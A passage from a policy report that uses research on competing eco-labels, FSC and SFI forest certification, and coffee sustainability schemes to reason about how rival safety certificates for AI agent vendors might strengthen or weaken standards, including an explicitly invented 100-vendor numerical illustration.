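A second label did more harm when most firms could have met the strict standard fairly cheaply, because the lenient label then mainly gave them a way to do less. It also did more harm when buyers paid most of the premium for the first small improvement. In a simulation with that kind of premium, the NGO's share of firms fell from 80% to 20%, and total improvement dropped sharply. A second label was more likely to help when a few firms had low costs and most had high ones, because the NGO alone would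 have had to either loosen its standard or leave out most firms.

Fischer and Lyon suggest that competing labels may be useful in an industry's early years, when only a few specialists can improve cheaply, and more harmful later, as other firms catch up. The AI agent industry might be at that early stage now, but testing this would require data on different vendors' compliance costs. The effect of competing labels also depends on which label came first. In their model, adding an NGO's label to an existing industry label always helps, because the NGO enters only if it can increase total improvement.

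### An illustration with 100 vendors

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what buyers will pay for the lenient certificate.

In a hypothetical market of 100 agent vendors, the cost of meeting a strict standard ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor that meets the standard removes 10 units of risk and earns a premium of 60 from buyers. The 60 vendors with costs below 60 join, which removes 600 units of risk.

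Now a second sponsor offers a lenient standard that costs each vendor a fifth as much and removes 4 units. If buyers pay a premium of 16 for it, a vendor whose strict cost is 55 earns 5 with either certificate (60 − 55 for the strict one, 16 − 11 for the lenient one). Vendors with lower strict costs stay with the strict standard, those with strict costs between 55 and 80 choose the lenient one, and the rest get no certificate. If buyers can barely tell the certificates apart and pay 48 for the lenient one, the dividing line falls to a strict cost of 15, and every vendor above it chooses the lenient standard.

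| Premium for lenient certificate | Strict vendors | Lenient vendors | Uncertified vendors | Units of risk removed | Total vendor profit from certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 60 | 0 | 40 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 55 | 25 | 20 | 650 | 1,850 |
| 48 | 15 | 85 | 0 | 490 | 3,890 |

When the lenient standard's premium is 16, the five vendors that step down to it add 30 units of risk, while the 20 that had no certificate before reduce risk by 80. At a premium of 48, the 45 vendors that step down add 270 units, and the 40 newcomers reduce risk by 160. In this example, nobody adopts the lenient standard if its premium is below 12. It reduces overall risk at premiums between 12 and about 33, and increases it above that.

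Vendors earn more than twice as much in the last row as they do without the lenient standard, even though less risk is removed. They would have good reason to promote a lenient certificate and to say as little as possible about how it differs from the strict one. Buyers in that row pay 12 per unit of risk removed for the lenient certificate and 6 for the strict one.

The lenient standard in this example removes 40% as much risk as the strict one for 20% of the cost. If it removed only 20% as much, the total at a premium of 16 would be 600, the same as with no lenient standard, which is Fischer and Lyon's canceling result.

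### Labels with several tiers

A sponsor could try to avoid choosing between reach and strictness by offering tiers, such as silver and gold. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, studied this in a somewhat different model, with two kinds of firm, low-cost and high-cost, and buyers who differ in how much they will pay for quality.

When each sponsor could offer only one standard, competition was sometimes better for the environment than the NGO alone, provided that the cost gap was wide and most firms were high-cost. When both could offer tiers, the only stable outcome was for both to offer the same two, with the upper tier at the level most profitable for low-cost firms and the lower tier at the level most profitable for high-cost firms. This outcome was always worse for the environment than the NGO alone.

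The NGO can't insist on a stricter upper tier than the trade association's, because low-cost firms would adopt the association's instead. It does have some influence over the lower tier. Left alone, the association would make that tier very weak so that it didn't compete with the upper one. But the NGO can offer high-cost firms a standard that is both stricter and more profitable, and they will adopt it. The two sponsors therefore converge on the standards that suit each group of firms, though an observer might take their identical tiers for a healthy consensus.

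Fischer and Lyon admit that the result seems to contradict practice, where NGOs often set standards tougher than industry would like and many labels have a single level. They suggest that firms' costs may not vary enough to justify tiers, or that tiers may confuse shoppers. They also show that if the sponsors coordinated on a tougher upper tier and a weaker lower one, firms could earn more with no loss to the environment, or the environment could benefit with no loss of profit. Sponsors of agent standards might in principle achieve something similar through agreements like those that MOSAIC's members hope to reach on terms and roadmaps. But they would have to agree on how strict the standards should be, which is much harder than agreeing on definitions.

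Sponsors may also value wide use of their standards for its own sake. *Label Battles* (Poret, 2016) models two competing NGOs that each value both the strictness of their own label and the quantity of goods that carry it, though one cares mostly about strictness and the other mostly about quantity. Competition lowers the strict label's standard but raises average quality, weighted by sales. Looking only at the strict label would therefore give the false impression of a race to the bottom. In the model, both labels survive only if the NGOs' preferences are very different.

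### Buyers who can't tell labels apart

In Fischer and Lyon's models, buyers know what every label means, but real buyers often don't. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) cites a Dutch study of environmental labels in which the share of consumers with at least an adequate understanding ranged from 9% to 91% across labels.

*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models buyers who are unsure how strict a label is, and so have to guess whether a labeled product is good or the label is easy to get. If they already think badly of the product, they tend to conclude that the label is easy. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he didn't want to join a club that would have him as a member. Because of this effect, the firms that most need to prove themselves benefit least from a label. If an unknown company like Deskhand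 passed a demanding audit, the retailer might respond by thinking less of the auditor.

In a simple case with one label and product quality spread evenly, a label of known strictness cuts the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality by half. If buyers don't know how strict the label is, the error falls by only a third.

If buyers can't tell which of ten labels is hard to get, they can infer from any one of them only that the product met the easiest standard. As the number of labels grows, the information in each one shrinks toward zero, and so does a firm's reason to pay for one. In this model, a strict sponsor loses clients even if no standard gets weaker. Firms also care who else uses a label. Those with bad reputations want the same label as respected firms, which want to avoid labels that disreputable firms have adopted.

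Harbaugh and colleagues think their model fits consumer goods better than sales between businesses, where buyers have strong reasons to find out what a standard requires. The retailer is a business with its own security department, so it should be less confused than a shopper buying coffee. The difference depends on how many agent standards there are and how much time its staff have to read them. A small shop that buys an agent online is probably closer to the consumer.

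In other models, too, a second label is riskier when buyers know less. *Multiplicity of eco-labels, competition, and the environment* (Ben Youssef and Abderrazak, 2009) finds that adding a label improves environmental quality when buyers have complete information. According to Fischer and Lyon's account of the paper, adding a label lowers environmental quality when buyers have to guess quality from prices. *Consumer confusion over the profusion of eco-labels* (Brécard, 2014) assumes that buyers see any label as a sign of quality but treat different labels as varieties of much the same thing. This assumption is close to the bottom row of the table, where buyers pay 48 for the lenient certificate and 60 for the strict one.

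Making the meaning of labels easier to learn, as a good crosswalk would, is the obvious remedy, but Heyes and colleagues show that it can do harm. In their model, buyers can spend effort to find out which of two labels is strict. As more of them do so, sellers change their prices, and in some plausible cases total environmental damage rises. More information therefore doesn't always help, though the result depends on how a few sellers set prices and doesn't show that confusion is usually better. Harbaugh and colleagues favor mandatory labels or a campaign to make one label the obvious choice, so that buyers notice when it is missing.

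### Why compatibility standards tend toward one winner

All of this applies differently to standards that connect products. A protocol for linking agents to outside tools becomes more useful as more tools and agents support it, which economists call a network effect.

Suppose one protocol is worth 10 to a vendor on its technical merits and a rival is worth 5, and each other company using a protocol adds 0.5 to its value. If 40 companies use the better protocol and 60 use the rival, the better protocol is worth 10 + 20 = 30 to a new vendor and the rival is worth 5 + 30 = 35. The vendor picks the rival, which makes the rival more attractive to the next vendor. A small lead can grow this way until nearly everyone uses the same protocol, even if it is technically worse.

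Katz and Shapiro's 1985 work on network effects stressed that people choose the network they expect others to join. They also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility with rivals, while small firms tend to favor it. Farrell and Saloner showed in the same year that an industry can get stuck with an old standard even when every firm would prefer a new one, because each is unsure that the others would follow. Chiao and colleagues recount that Farrell and Saloner compared ways to solve such problems in a 1988 paper. Committee negotiation was more likely than market competition to reach a good common standard but usually took longer, and a mixture of the two tended to work best.

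Network effects are much weaker for conduct standards. Deskhand's agent is no safer, and works no better with other software, when 500 other vendors hold the same certificate. But buyers recognize a popular certificate, and auditors have practice with it. These advantages favor whichever standard becomes familiar first, and a lenient standard may become familiar sooner than a strict one because more vendors can meet it.

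Network effects can affect safety indirectly by making the owner of a popular protocol or platform a gatekeeper. Whether that owner requires a strict standard or accepts a weak one depends on its own interests and on pressure from others.

### Assumptions that may fail for AI agents

Most of these models describe eco-labels or technical standards from before 2020. Several of their assumptions look doubtful for agents.

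- Buyers know how lenient each certifier is. Lerner and Tirole's limit on leniency depends on this. Certifiers of agents are new and have little track record, so a vendor may be able to use one that is friendlier than buyers would accept if they knew. An established certifier could also relax its audits and live off its old reputation for a while.

- Certificates are accurate. An agent can behave differently after its vendor changes the underlying model or connects a new tool, so a certificate may describe a product that no longer exists. Evidence from other industries also shows that inspectors sometimes go easy on the clients who pay them.

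- The buyer cares about the harm. The premium in these models comes from buyers who want a cleaner or better product. A retailer may pay little to protect its shoppers' data unless it expects lawsuits, bad publicity or lost customers.

- Harm adds up evenly across vendors. In the example with 100 vendors, each strict certificate removes 10 units of risk, whoever holds it. In practice, one agent with access to millions of accounts could matter more than dozens of small ones. Attackers can also choose their targets, so protecting some agents may send them to others.

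- Strictness is a single number. The agent standards rank differently on human approval and on record-keeping, so a vendor can choose the one that is easy on its own weak point, even if that standard is demanding overall.

- Sponsors don't seek profit for themselves. Fischer and Lyon assume that outside donations or industry dues pay for the labels. They reject an older model by Lizzeri, in which a for-profit certifier sets a low standard and takes the gains through high fees, because environmental certifiers are often close to bankruptcy. That reason doesn't apply to a company that sells certificates for agents. Nor does Lizzeri's model quite fit a sponsor that also sells insurance, since such a sponsor may have to pay when a certified agent fails. Its incentives depend on how much of the loss it bears and how much it earns from each additional certificate.

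## Forest certification: an environmentalists' label against an industry label

The two timber labels that Fischer and Lyon had in mind for their model have competed in the United States since the mid-1990s. Researchers have compared them repeatedly, sometimes clause by clause, but disagree about whether the rivalry made the rules stricter. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies defined strictness differently.

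### How three labels came about

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. That failure led environmental groups to try labels instead, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). The groups created the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 with retailers and other organizations. FSC writes the standard, accredited certifiers inspect forests against it, and owners who pass may put the FSC label on their wood. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, note that the label rewarded companies for good forestry, which boycotts had not done.

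The US timber industry set up its own program, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), a year later, as *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013) recounts. SFI began under the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body. The association required all its members to comply, according to SEJ, a society of environmental journalists. SFI therefore started with most of the big companies already enrolled, while FSC had to persuade owners one at a time.

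Forest owners in Europe launched a third scheme, PEFC (now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification), in 1999. It checks national schemes against a common benchmark and endorses those that pass. This form of mutual recognition lets wood from many countries carry one label. PEFC endorsed SFI in 2005.

The three programs differ in who sets their standards. FSC's members vote in three chambers, which represent economic, social and environmental interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between richer and poorer countries, so that no group can dominate. In PEFC, forest owners have the most influence. At SFI, a task group drafts each revision, a committee reviews it and the board gives final approval, while an outside panel observes (SFI 2021). SFI is now a separate nonprofit. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* describes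 both American programs as balancing environmental, social and economic interests, a description that would not have fit SFI in 1994.

SFI now covers more than 370 million acres in the United States and Canada, according to *Sustainable Forestry Initiative*, an encyclopedia article. Worldwide, FSC covered roughly 400 million acres in the mid-2020s, and PEFC's schemes, which include SFI, covered more than 700 million. These totals overlap because some forests hold both certificates. The industry-backed schemes cover much more land, but FSC, the environmentalists' label, has survived for more than thirty years and, unlike some coffee labels, has not merged with its rival.

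### Clearcuts, streams and outside audits

A clearcut removes all or nearly all the trees in an area at once. SFI's 2022 standard limits the average clearcut to 120 acres, with exceptions for legal requirements, ecological goals and emergencies. It sets no maximum for a single clearcut, so a company that made four clearcuts of 60 acres and one of 300 would comply, with an average of 108 acres.

FSC's American standard limits the size of logged openings differently by region. On the Pacific Coast, the version in force since April 2026 (FSC (2026)) requires openings in even-aged forests to average less than 40 acres, with none above 60. In any opening larger than 6 acres, the owner must leave 10% to 30% of the original trees standing, measured by trunk area. In the Ozarks, an opening with no trees left standing can't exceed 2 acres. The limits are looser on plantations, where openings without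 standing trees may average 40 acres and reach 80, or more if the owner can justify it. For natural forests in the Southeast, the standard offers advice on size but sets no regional limit.

These limits have changed little. An older comparison by BuildingGreen, a publisher on sustainable construction, put the average allowed at about 40 acres under FSC and 120 under SFI.

Before clearcutting next to an earlier clearcut, an SFI company must wait until the new trees are three years old or five feet tall, though it may use another method if operational or economic considerations call for one. FSC's Pacific Coast rule requires both three years and an average height of five feet. SFI's limit can reasonably be looser because SFI places its clearcut rules under visual quality and recreation, where the aim is to protect the view, while FSC places them under environmental values, where the aim is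 to protect wildlife.

The FSC and SFI standards differ most in their rules for logging near streams. On the Pacific Coast, FSC requires a buffer of at least 150 feet on each side of any stream that supports native fish or supplies drinking water. Owners may cut single trees or small groups in the outer part of the buffer. In the inner 50 feet, they may cut only single trees and must keep heavy machines out except at designated crossings. SFI sets no buffer width, but it requires companies to meet or exceed the best practices that states recommend and to run a program that accounts for soil, terrain and other conditions. The two standards are closest in the Southeast, which BuildingGreen calls the largest wood producer in the world, because FSC also bases its buffers there on state best practices.

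SFI's biggest change has been in who checks compliance. Outside audits were originally voluntary, as BuildingGreen's editors noted in reply to a letter from Virga, who ran the trade association's forestry programs. Virga had stressed that the company under review didn't choose which sites the auditors sampled. Today every SFI certificate requires an independent audit, and the 2022 standard cites the international rules for certifiers that also apply to management systems such as ISO/IEC 42001.

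| Subject | SFI in earlier comparisons | SFI's 2022 standard | FSC's 2026 standard, Pacific Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clearcut | 120 acres | 120 acres | Under 40 acres; none above 60 |
| Streams with fish | Less strict than FSC on water quality | State best practices; no set width | 150 feet on each side with restricted felling |
| Forest turned to other uses | No specific policy in 2016 | Converted land can't be certified | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions |
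| Outside audit | Voluntary | Required | Required |

SFI's new rule on converted land adds a real restriction, but only on what the certificate covers. A company that turns part of a forest into building lots can no longer count those acres as certified, but it may keep its certificate for the rest. FSC prohibits the conversion itself, except in very small areas with clear conservation and social benefits. It also forbids certificate holders from taking part in certain unacceptable activities on land outside the certificate. A vendor like Deskhand, which might leave its refund-paying agent out of an audit, would find SFI's approach much easier to comply with.

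### Which rules became stricter

Early observers saw the rival programs become more alike. Lawson and Cashore reported in 2003 that FSC had made some principles more palatable to industry, while SFI had made many of its flexible rules more systematic and given up some of its control over policy. A study of Finland likewise found that FSC and PEFC had grown more alike there. Christine Overdevest, a sociologist, is among those who attribute such convergence to competition, since each program responds to the other's moves and large buyers push both in the same direction.

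Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, thought researchers were using "stringency" to mean different things. They separated a standard's scope (which issues it covers), its prescriptiveness (how firmly it tells a company what to do) and its performance levels (how much it requires, such as the number of acres or feet). The most prescriptive rules leave no discretion and require a result, such as a maximum clearcut size. A requirement to have a plan or program is less prescriptive, because the company largely decides what goes into it.

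They then examined the American FSC standard and the SFI standard on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016, using a list of issues from a report for the US Green Building Council. Both programs made major revisions in 2010. The table shows how the prescriptiveness of each standard changed that year.

| Change in 2010 | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| The program that was already stricter pulled further ahead | 18 |
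| Both became stricter in parallel | 3 |
| The less strict program tightened and narrowed the gap | 1 |
| The stricter program tightened while the other loosened | 3 |
| The stricter program loosened toward the other | 2 |
| Both loosened in parallel | 0 |
| No change | 21 |

Judge-Lord and colleagues call the overall pattern upward divergence. On 21 of the 27 issues that changed, the leader extended its lead, so the rivals did not converge at a higher level. They also did not loosen their standards in parallel, as they would have in a race to the bottom.

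Only FSC added requirements on 16 issues, almost all of them ecological, and it was already the stricter program on every one. Only SFI added requirements on four others, and it was already stricter on three of them: using more of each felled tree, educating the public and training workers. Rules on these three issues cost companies little, because firms would often do such things anyway and the whole industry benefits from a better reputation and a skilled workforce. Counting new requirements would therefore give SFI as much credit for a public education program as FSC for protecting a stream.

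The gap narrowed slightly in 2015, when SFI alone revised its standard. SFI tightened its rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land, where FSC had been at least as strict and where compliance probably costs money. Scope barely changed over the whole period.

That last finding helps explain the earlier disagreement, because two standards can cover the same issues but have very different requirements. SFI protects "Forests with Exceptional Conservation Value" and FSC protects "High Conservation Value Forests," but SFI's rules are much less prescriptive. A crosswalk that recorded only whether each standard covered the subject would show a match.

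Judge-Lord and colleagues also compared the international requirements of PEFC, which is industry-backed, with FSC's global principles from 2008 to 2015. PEFC's requirements became more prescriptive at a slightly faster rate, and PEFC added requirements on labor and Indigenous rights. FSC remained stricter on social issues and considerably stricter on ecological ones, but the gap was smaller than between the two American standards.

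These totals count all 48 issues equally, although some matter far more for forests than others. The study also compares two texts without a baseline from an industry that has no competing standards, so it can't show whether SFI would have been stricter or laxer without FSC. Cashore co-wrote several of the main studies of this rivalry, so the literature is less independent than its size suggests.

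The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) took two years to revise its standard for 2022, with comments or participation from nearly 2,300 people and organizations, according to SFI (2021). The revision strengthened or added rules on forest conversion, tree planting on land without forest, soil health, climate and fire. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) took much longer to replace its 2010 American standard. It approved the new one in July 2025 and gave certificate holders 18 months from April 2026 to comply, and longer for some requirements. Strict rules that a broad membership must agree on can take a long time to update, which would be a bigger problem for AI agent standards than for forestry standards.

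### Pressure from campaigns, retailers and builders

SEJ reported that FSC certification was costly for American timber companies and generally earned them no premium. It could, however, give them access to customers. In Fischer and Lyon's model, by contrast, companies adopt a strict label because buyers pay more for it.

The most important customer was Home Depot, the country's largest lumber retailer. After environmental activists campaigned against its sale of old-growth wood, Home Depot committed in 1999 to favoring FSC-certified products. *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003) cites press reports from 2000 that the home builders Centex and Kaufman had agreed not to buy endangered wood, that builders' announcements had headed off nationwide protests, and that the retailer Lowe's would stop selling products from endangered forests. Activists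 could picket a store that cared about its reputation more easily than they could inspect millions of acres or persuade every shopper to read a label.

This pressure had mixed results at J.D. Irving, a family-owned Canadian company that managed over 2 million hectares of woodland. Irving supported FSC early, when most of its competitors hesitated or preferred industry programs. Critics had attacked its forestry, Home Depot was a customer, and Lawson and Cashore think it also wanted to stand out as an environmental leader. It certified land in New Brunswick in 1998 and in Maine in 2000.

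Irving then withdrew from FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces but stayed with it in the US Northeast, although the forests were similar. FSC wrote regional rules through local committees. In the Northeast, environmental groups and companies had worked together before and agreed early on clear procedures. In the Maritimes, groups that felt governments had shut them out for decades saw the FSC process as a chance to restrain the industry. Irving had volunteered for FSC's strict standard, but it felt excluded and left. Most large companies in the Maritimes got certificates under ISO 14001, an easier standard that was already available. It covers environmental management systems and contains no rules for forests.

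*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares case studies of the same contest for acceptance in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Such case studies are better at tracing how support shifted than at measuring how much each cause contributed. The book describes programs winning support partly by changing what companies wanted, for example through pressure from customers, and partly by changing their own rules to suit the companies. The first approach worked best where producers depended on foreign buyers and a few large firms owned or managed most of the forest. Small landowners, who sold locally and had no brand to protect, were much harder to persuade.

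Public comparisons gave buyers evidence to cite. In 2001 the nonprofit Meridian Institute published a detailed comparison paid for by Home Depot, FSC and the industry's trade association. It named no winner, but it found SFI less strict than FSC on clearcutting, old growth, endangered species, water quality and biodiversity, according to Pro Builder, a trade magazine. It also observed that SFI often assumed existing laws would meet environmental and social goals, as Trellis (2005) reports, and that SFI had no consistent way to trace labeled wood to a certified forest. SFI now has a separate standard for tracing wood. Nobody can prove that the comparison caused this change, but an industry can't easily dismiss a report that its own association helped pay for.

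Green-building credits gave FSC a different kind of advantage. LEED, the US Green Building Council's rating system, awards points toward a certificate for a whole building. For years, a project could earn the point for certified wood only if at least half of its new wood, by cost, was FSC-certified. An architect one point short of a certificate therefore had a reason to specify FSC wood even if the building's tenants had never heard of FSC.

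The industry fought this rule by asking the council to accept SFI wood as well. The council considered replacing its preference for FSC with a benchmark that any scheme could try to meet, but in 2010 the proposal failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed from the council's members. The governors of Maine and Georgia then ordered state building projects to avoid rating systems that didn't give SFI equal credit. In 2016 the council opened a trial route through which wood from SFI and other PEFC-endorsed schemes could count. The council's preference had helped FSC, the stricter label, for more than a decade, but it also gave the industry a single target for its lobbying.

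Each of these levers relied on an organization with market power deciding that the two labels were not equivalent. Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012), in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime*, start from the worry that having many schemes in one field invites forum shopping, and look for ways the schemes can strengthen each other instead. Their main example is the European Union's effort to keep out illegal timber, which links private certificates to legal requirements.

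### Whether FSC loosened and SFI enforced

Critics of the optimistic account argue that the rivals moved toward each other, with FSC loosening its requirements to keep its clients. Some evidence supports this. Lawson and Cashore had noted FSC's concessions to industry by 2003. In 2010 FSC's American standard dropped requirements on land tenure and on benefits to local communities, the only two issues on which Judge-Lord and colleagues found FSC becoming less strict and closer to its rival.

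FSC long excluded owners responsible for replacing natural forest with plantations after 1994. The 2026 standard admits them if the conversion happened before the end of 2020 and they repair the social harm in full and the environmental harm in proportion. An environmentalist could call this an amnesty, but it could also restore forest that a permanent ban would have left as plantation. The outcome will depend on how much repair certifiers require.

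Overall, the record doesn't support the claim that competition weakened FSC's standard. The 2010 revision tightened many more rules than it relaxed, FSC's Pacific Coast clearcut limit is still about a third of SFI's, and its ecological lead grew. But the concessions on community benefits and tenure affected people with little market power, and a retailer worried about pickets over old-growth trees might not have noticed those changes.

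The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Judge-Lord and colleagues deliberately left out audits and penalties, so their study can't show whether SFI's stricter written rules led to stricter checks. An early case suggests they might not have. Environmentalists pointed out that Pacific Lumber was formally in compliance with SFI when California suspended the company's license to practice forestry, after hundreds of violations of state rules. ForestEthics and Greenpeace were still accusing SFI of greenwashing in their 2013 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

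Loose wording also weakens audits, even when the auditor is independent. SFI's published list of comments from the consultation on its 2022 standard includes a complaint that ambiguous rules let auditors decide how much detail they wanted to see. The commenter asked SFI to make it "abundantly clear" that the company decides how to use any flexibility in the rules. SFI's reviewers replied that changes to the rules on conversion dealt with the point. If the company decides what a flexible rule means, an auditor can do little more than confirm that the company has a program and follows it.

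SFI's defenders can fairly reply that mandatory outside audits are a large improvement on voluntary ones, and that critics seldom apply the same test to FSC. FSC US (2018) sets out a graded response to violations, with a minor request for correction when an owner fails a single indicator and a major one when it fails a whole criterion. But FSC's clients also choose and pay their own certifiers, which compete for business and may differ in how strictly they inspect, and FSC's main remedy is to exclude the most lenient ones. WWF (2021) maintains that schemes run by a mix of interests are more likely to make certificate holders comply. However, WWF helped to found FSC, and its account of its own experience is weaker evidence than a count of inspections and penalties would be.

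### Whether the forests changed

A certified forest may have been in good condition before certification. Careful owners find certification cheaper, so they are more likely to apply. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified land will therefore exaggerate the benefit. Studies of cause and effect try to correct for this by comparing certified forests with similar uncertified ones, or by following both groups over time.

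Coria and Nordén (2018), in *Has Forest Certification Reduced Forest Degradation in Sweden?*, used official inventory data to compare small private owners with and without certificates. Certification had not improved any of the environmental outcomes they measured, even though FSC and PEFC both have many members in Sweden, where FSC grew fastest until PEFC caught up. Swedish owners already had to follow national forestry law, which may have left certification little to add. Coria and Nordén concluded that the schemes needed stricter rules and better monitoring.

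Results from tropical forests are mixed. In Mexico, Allen Blackman and colleagues compared changes in deforestation between FSC-certified forests and similar uncertified ones, and detected no effect from certification. Using Indonesian data from 2000 to 2008, Daniela Miteva and colleagues estimated that FSC certification of logging concessions reduced deforestation by about 5 percentage points. They also found less air pollution in nearby villages.

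Deforestation is an imperfect test of FSC, since most of its rules concern how owners log a forest that remains a forest. A satellite image can show that trees have gone, but it's much less likely to show whether a logger kept machines away from a stream. The American studies of rule changes measure the stream rule exactly but include no field checks of streams.

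## Coffee: many sustainability labels, some owned by the buyers

Timber buyers in the United States mostly chose between FSC and SFI, but coffee buyers can choose among more than a dozen sustainability schemes. Two of the best-known belong to companies that buy the coffee, Starbucks and Nespresso. *Coffee and Sustainability* (Luna and Trottier-Michaud, 2026) reports that between 24% and 42% of the coffee grown in 2023 complied with an independent standard. The range is wide because one farm can hold several certificates, and each scheme then counts the same beans.

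### What the schemes ask of farmers and buyers

| Scheme | Who started it | Price | Labor | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairtrade | Development groups | Minimum price plus a premium | No forced or child labor; farmers organize in democratic cooperatives | Bans the most hazardous pesticides; pays more for organic coffee |
| Rainforest Alliance | An environmental NGO | Required payment above the market price; no set amount for coffee | Minimum wage; farms must look for child labor and remedy it | No clearing of natural forest; limits on pesticides |
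| UTZ (now part of Rainforest Alliance) | A grower in Guatemala and a Dutch roaster | Premium negotiated with the buyer | No forced or child labor; safety training | Careful use of pesticides, fertilizer and water |
| 4C | German coffee industry and development agency | No minimum | Bars the worst abuses, such as forced labor | Bars the worst practices, such as clearing primary forest |
| Starbucks C.A.F.E. Practices | Starbucks, with an environmental NGO | No minimum; suppliers document what farmers received | Scorecard, with a few absolute bans | Scorecard on soil, water and wildlife |
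| Nespresso AAA | Nespresso, with Rainforest Alliance | Premium for beans that meet its quality standard | Rules on safety and treatment of workers | Rules on water and biodiversity |

Fairtrade makes the strongest demand on buyers, although its minimum price matters only when the market price falls below it. Coffee sold for more than $2 a pound from April 2024 and briefly passed $4 in March 2025. Fairtrade America's *Fairtrade Strengthens Safety Net for Coffee Farmers* announced updated minimum prices to reflect higher production costs.

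4C, the least demanding of the independent schemes, has become the largest. It certified 1.83 million tonnes in 2023, slightly more than Rainforest Alliance and about three times as much as Fairtrade. Between 2019 and 2023, 4C's volume grew by 3.3% a year, while Fairtrade's shrank by 8.5% a year. These figures are consistent with the worry that lenient labels displace stricter ones, but they don't prove that buyers left Fairtrade for 4C.

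### Why the standards grew alike but stayed separate

*The Emergence of a Standards Market* (Reinecke, Manning and Von Hagen, 2012) examines why rival coffee standards with similar goals mostly hadn't merged. It found that the standards had converged on what it calls the "rules of the game" but still differed in what they offered buyers and farmers.

The rules of the game cover how a respectable standards body operates, such as how it consults the people affected and arranges audits. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards bodies, publishes codes of good practice on these matters. Sponsors who follow the same procedures can still specialize. Fairtrade could keep its minimum price, Rainforest Alliance its focus on forests, and UTZ its emphasis on farm management and tracing beans to their source.

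Reinecke and colleagues argue that the shared rules made it easier for groups to create and maintain their own standards. A newcomer could adopt the accepted procedures and look credible without matching anyone else's requirements. Shared procedures therefore helped keep the market crowded. The common terms that MOSAIC's members want for AI standards could have the same effect.

### Scoring the rules

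*Indicators to compare and assess the institutional strength of voluntary sustainability standards* (Dietz, Auffenberg and colleagues, 2018) compares what the coffee schemes demand. It lists topics that a coffee standard might regulate and uses each scheme's requirements and enforcement documents to rate how strictly the scheme addresses each topic, from 0 to 3. It combines the ratings into an index with environmental, social, economic and enforcement parts.

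Daily Coffee News' *Ranking Certifications* (2018) reported that UTZ, Fair Trade USA and Rainforest Alliance scored best, while Nespresso AAA, 4C and Starbucks C.A.F.E. Practices were weaker. It also reported that independent certificates, especially those with NGO support, generally scored higher than the schemes it described as using self-assessment, including the Starbucks and Nespresso programs.

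That description is disputable, since outside firms inspect Starbucks's suppliers, and some researchers count both programs as third-party verified. Luna and Trottier-Michaud classify them as second-party assurance, because a third-party scheme can't be owned or managed by the buyer and must have an independent body overseeing the auditors. Even an inspector with no stake in the farm may work under rules that the farm's customer wrote.

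Standards score higher on the index for covering more issues as well as for being stricter. Organic standards rank low because they cover a narrow set of issues, even though they are very strict about synthetic chemicals. The overall ranking would therefore be a poor guide for a buyer who cares only about pesticides.

Weaker industry schemes also appear outside coffee. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* (Benkeser, Matisoff and colleagues, 2018) compared 51 agricultural labels. It measured stringency by the number of requirements and how critical each was to getting the label, and estimated the range of public benefits that compliance would bring. Labels sponsored by industry had less stringent requirements and provided fewer public benefits. This association doesn't establish that sponsorship caused the leniency, because industry might mainly sponsor labels for crops where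 strict rules would be expensive.

UTZ doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it scored near the top of the coffee index even though a roaster helped found it. UTZ had to persuade many buyers and outside groups to trust it, whereas Starbucks needs its scheme mainly to manage its own supply.

### Strict rules that changed little on farms

High scores on paper didn't always lead to different farming. *The Impact of VSS on Sustainable Coffee Production in Latin America* (Dietz, Grabs and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 1,900 small farmers in Honduras, Colombia and Costa Rica. It matched certified farmers with uncertified farmers who were similar in age, education, farm size and other characteristics, and compared them on 38 indicators, from income and child labor to erosion and shade.

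Across all the schemes, 63% of the comparisons showed no significant difference. About a quarter favored the certified farmers, and 10% favored the uncertified ones. Farms with both Fairtrade and organic certificates had the best results, doing better on 61% of indicators, followed by Rainforest Alliance farms at 55%. Rainforest Alliance farms did worst on the environment.

4C made no significant difference on 80% of indicators, Nespresso on 79% and Starbucks on 73%. This is consistent with their low index scores. But UTZ, one of the strictest schemes on paper, made no significant difference on 76%.

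Dietz and colleagues think UTZ expanded faster than its support for farmers. In Honduras, the average UTZ group had 800 producers. Farms that join a scheme early tend to be close to compliance already. Later ones need more training and equipment, but the money available for each farm usually falls. Strict rules worked best where farmers also received high premiums and a lot of practical help.

The field results are weaker evidence against the company schemes than against UTZ. The survey compared UTZ farmers with farmers who had no certificate. Many Starbucks and Nespresso suppliers, however, belonged to cooperatives that already held Fairtrade certificates, so the survey measured only what the company scheme added to Fairtrade.

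### What buyer ownership did to farmers' bargaining position

*The Rise of Buyer-Driven Sustainability Governance* (2017) traces company-owned standards to the power of buyers in the coffee trade and to their coming to treat sustainability as part of managing their supply chains. Luna and Trottier-Michaud estimate that some of the largest roasters together bought 3.4 million tonnes in 2024, equal to nearly 43% of world exports. By contrast, 95% of the world's 12.5 million coffee farms cover five hectares or less.

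A farmer can show a Rainforest Alliance certificate to any buyer who recognizes it, while a good score from Starbucks is less useful in negotiations with Nestlé. When the buyer also sets the requirements, a farmer who objects to unreasonable ones risks losing the sale. Dietz and colleagues warn that training and financing from roasters or traders can also make small farmers dependent on those companies.

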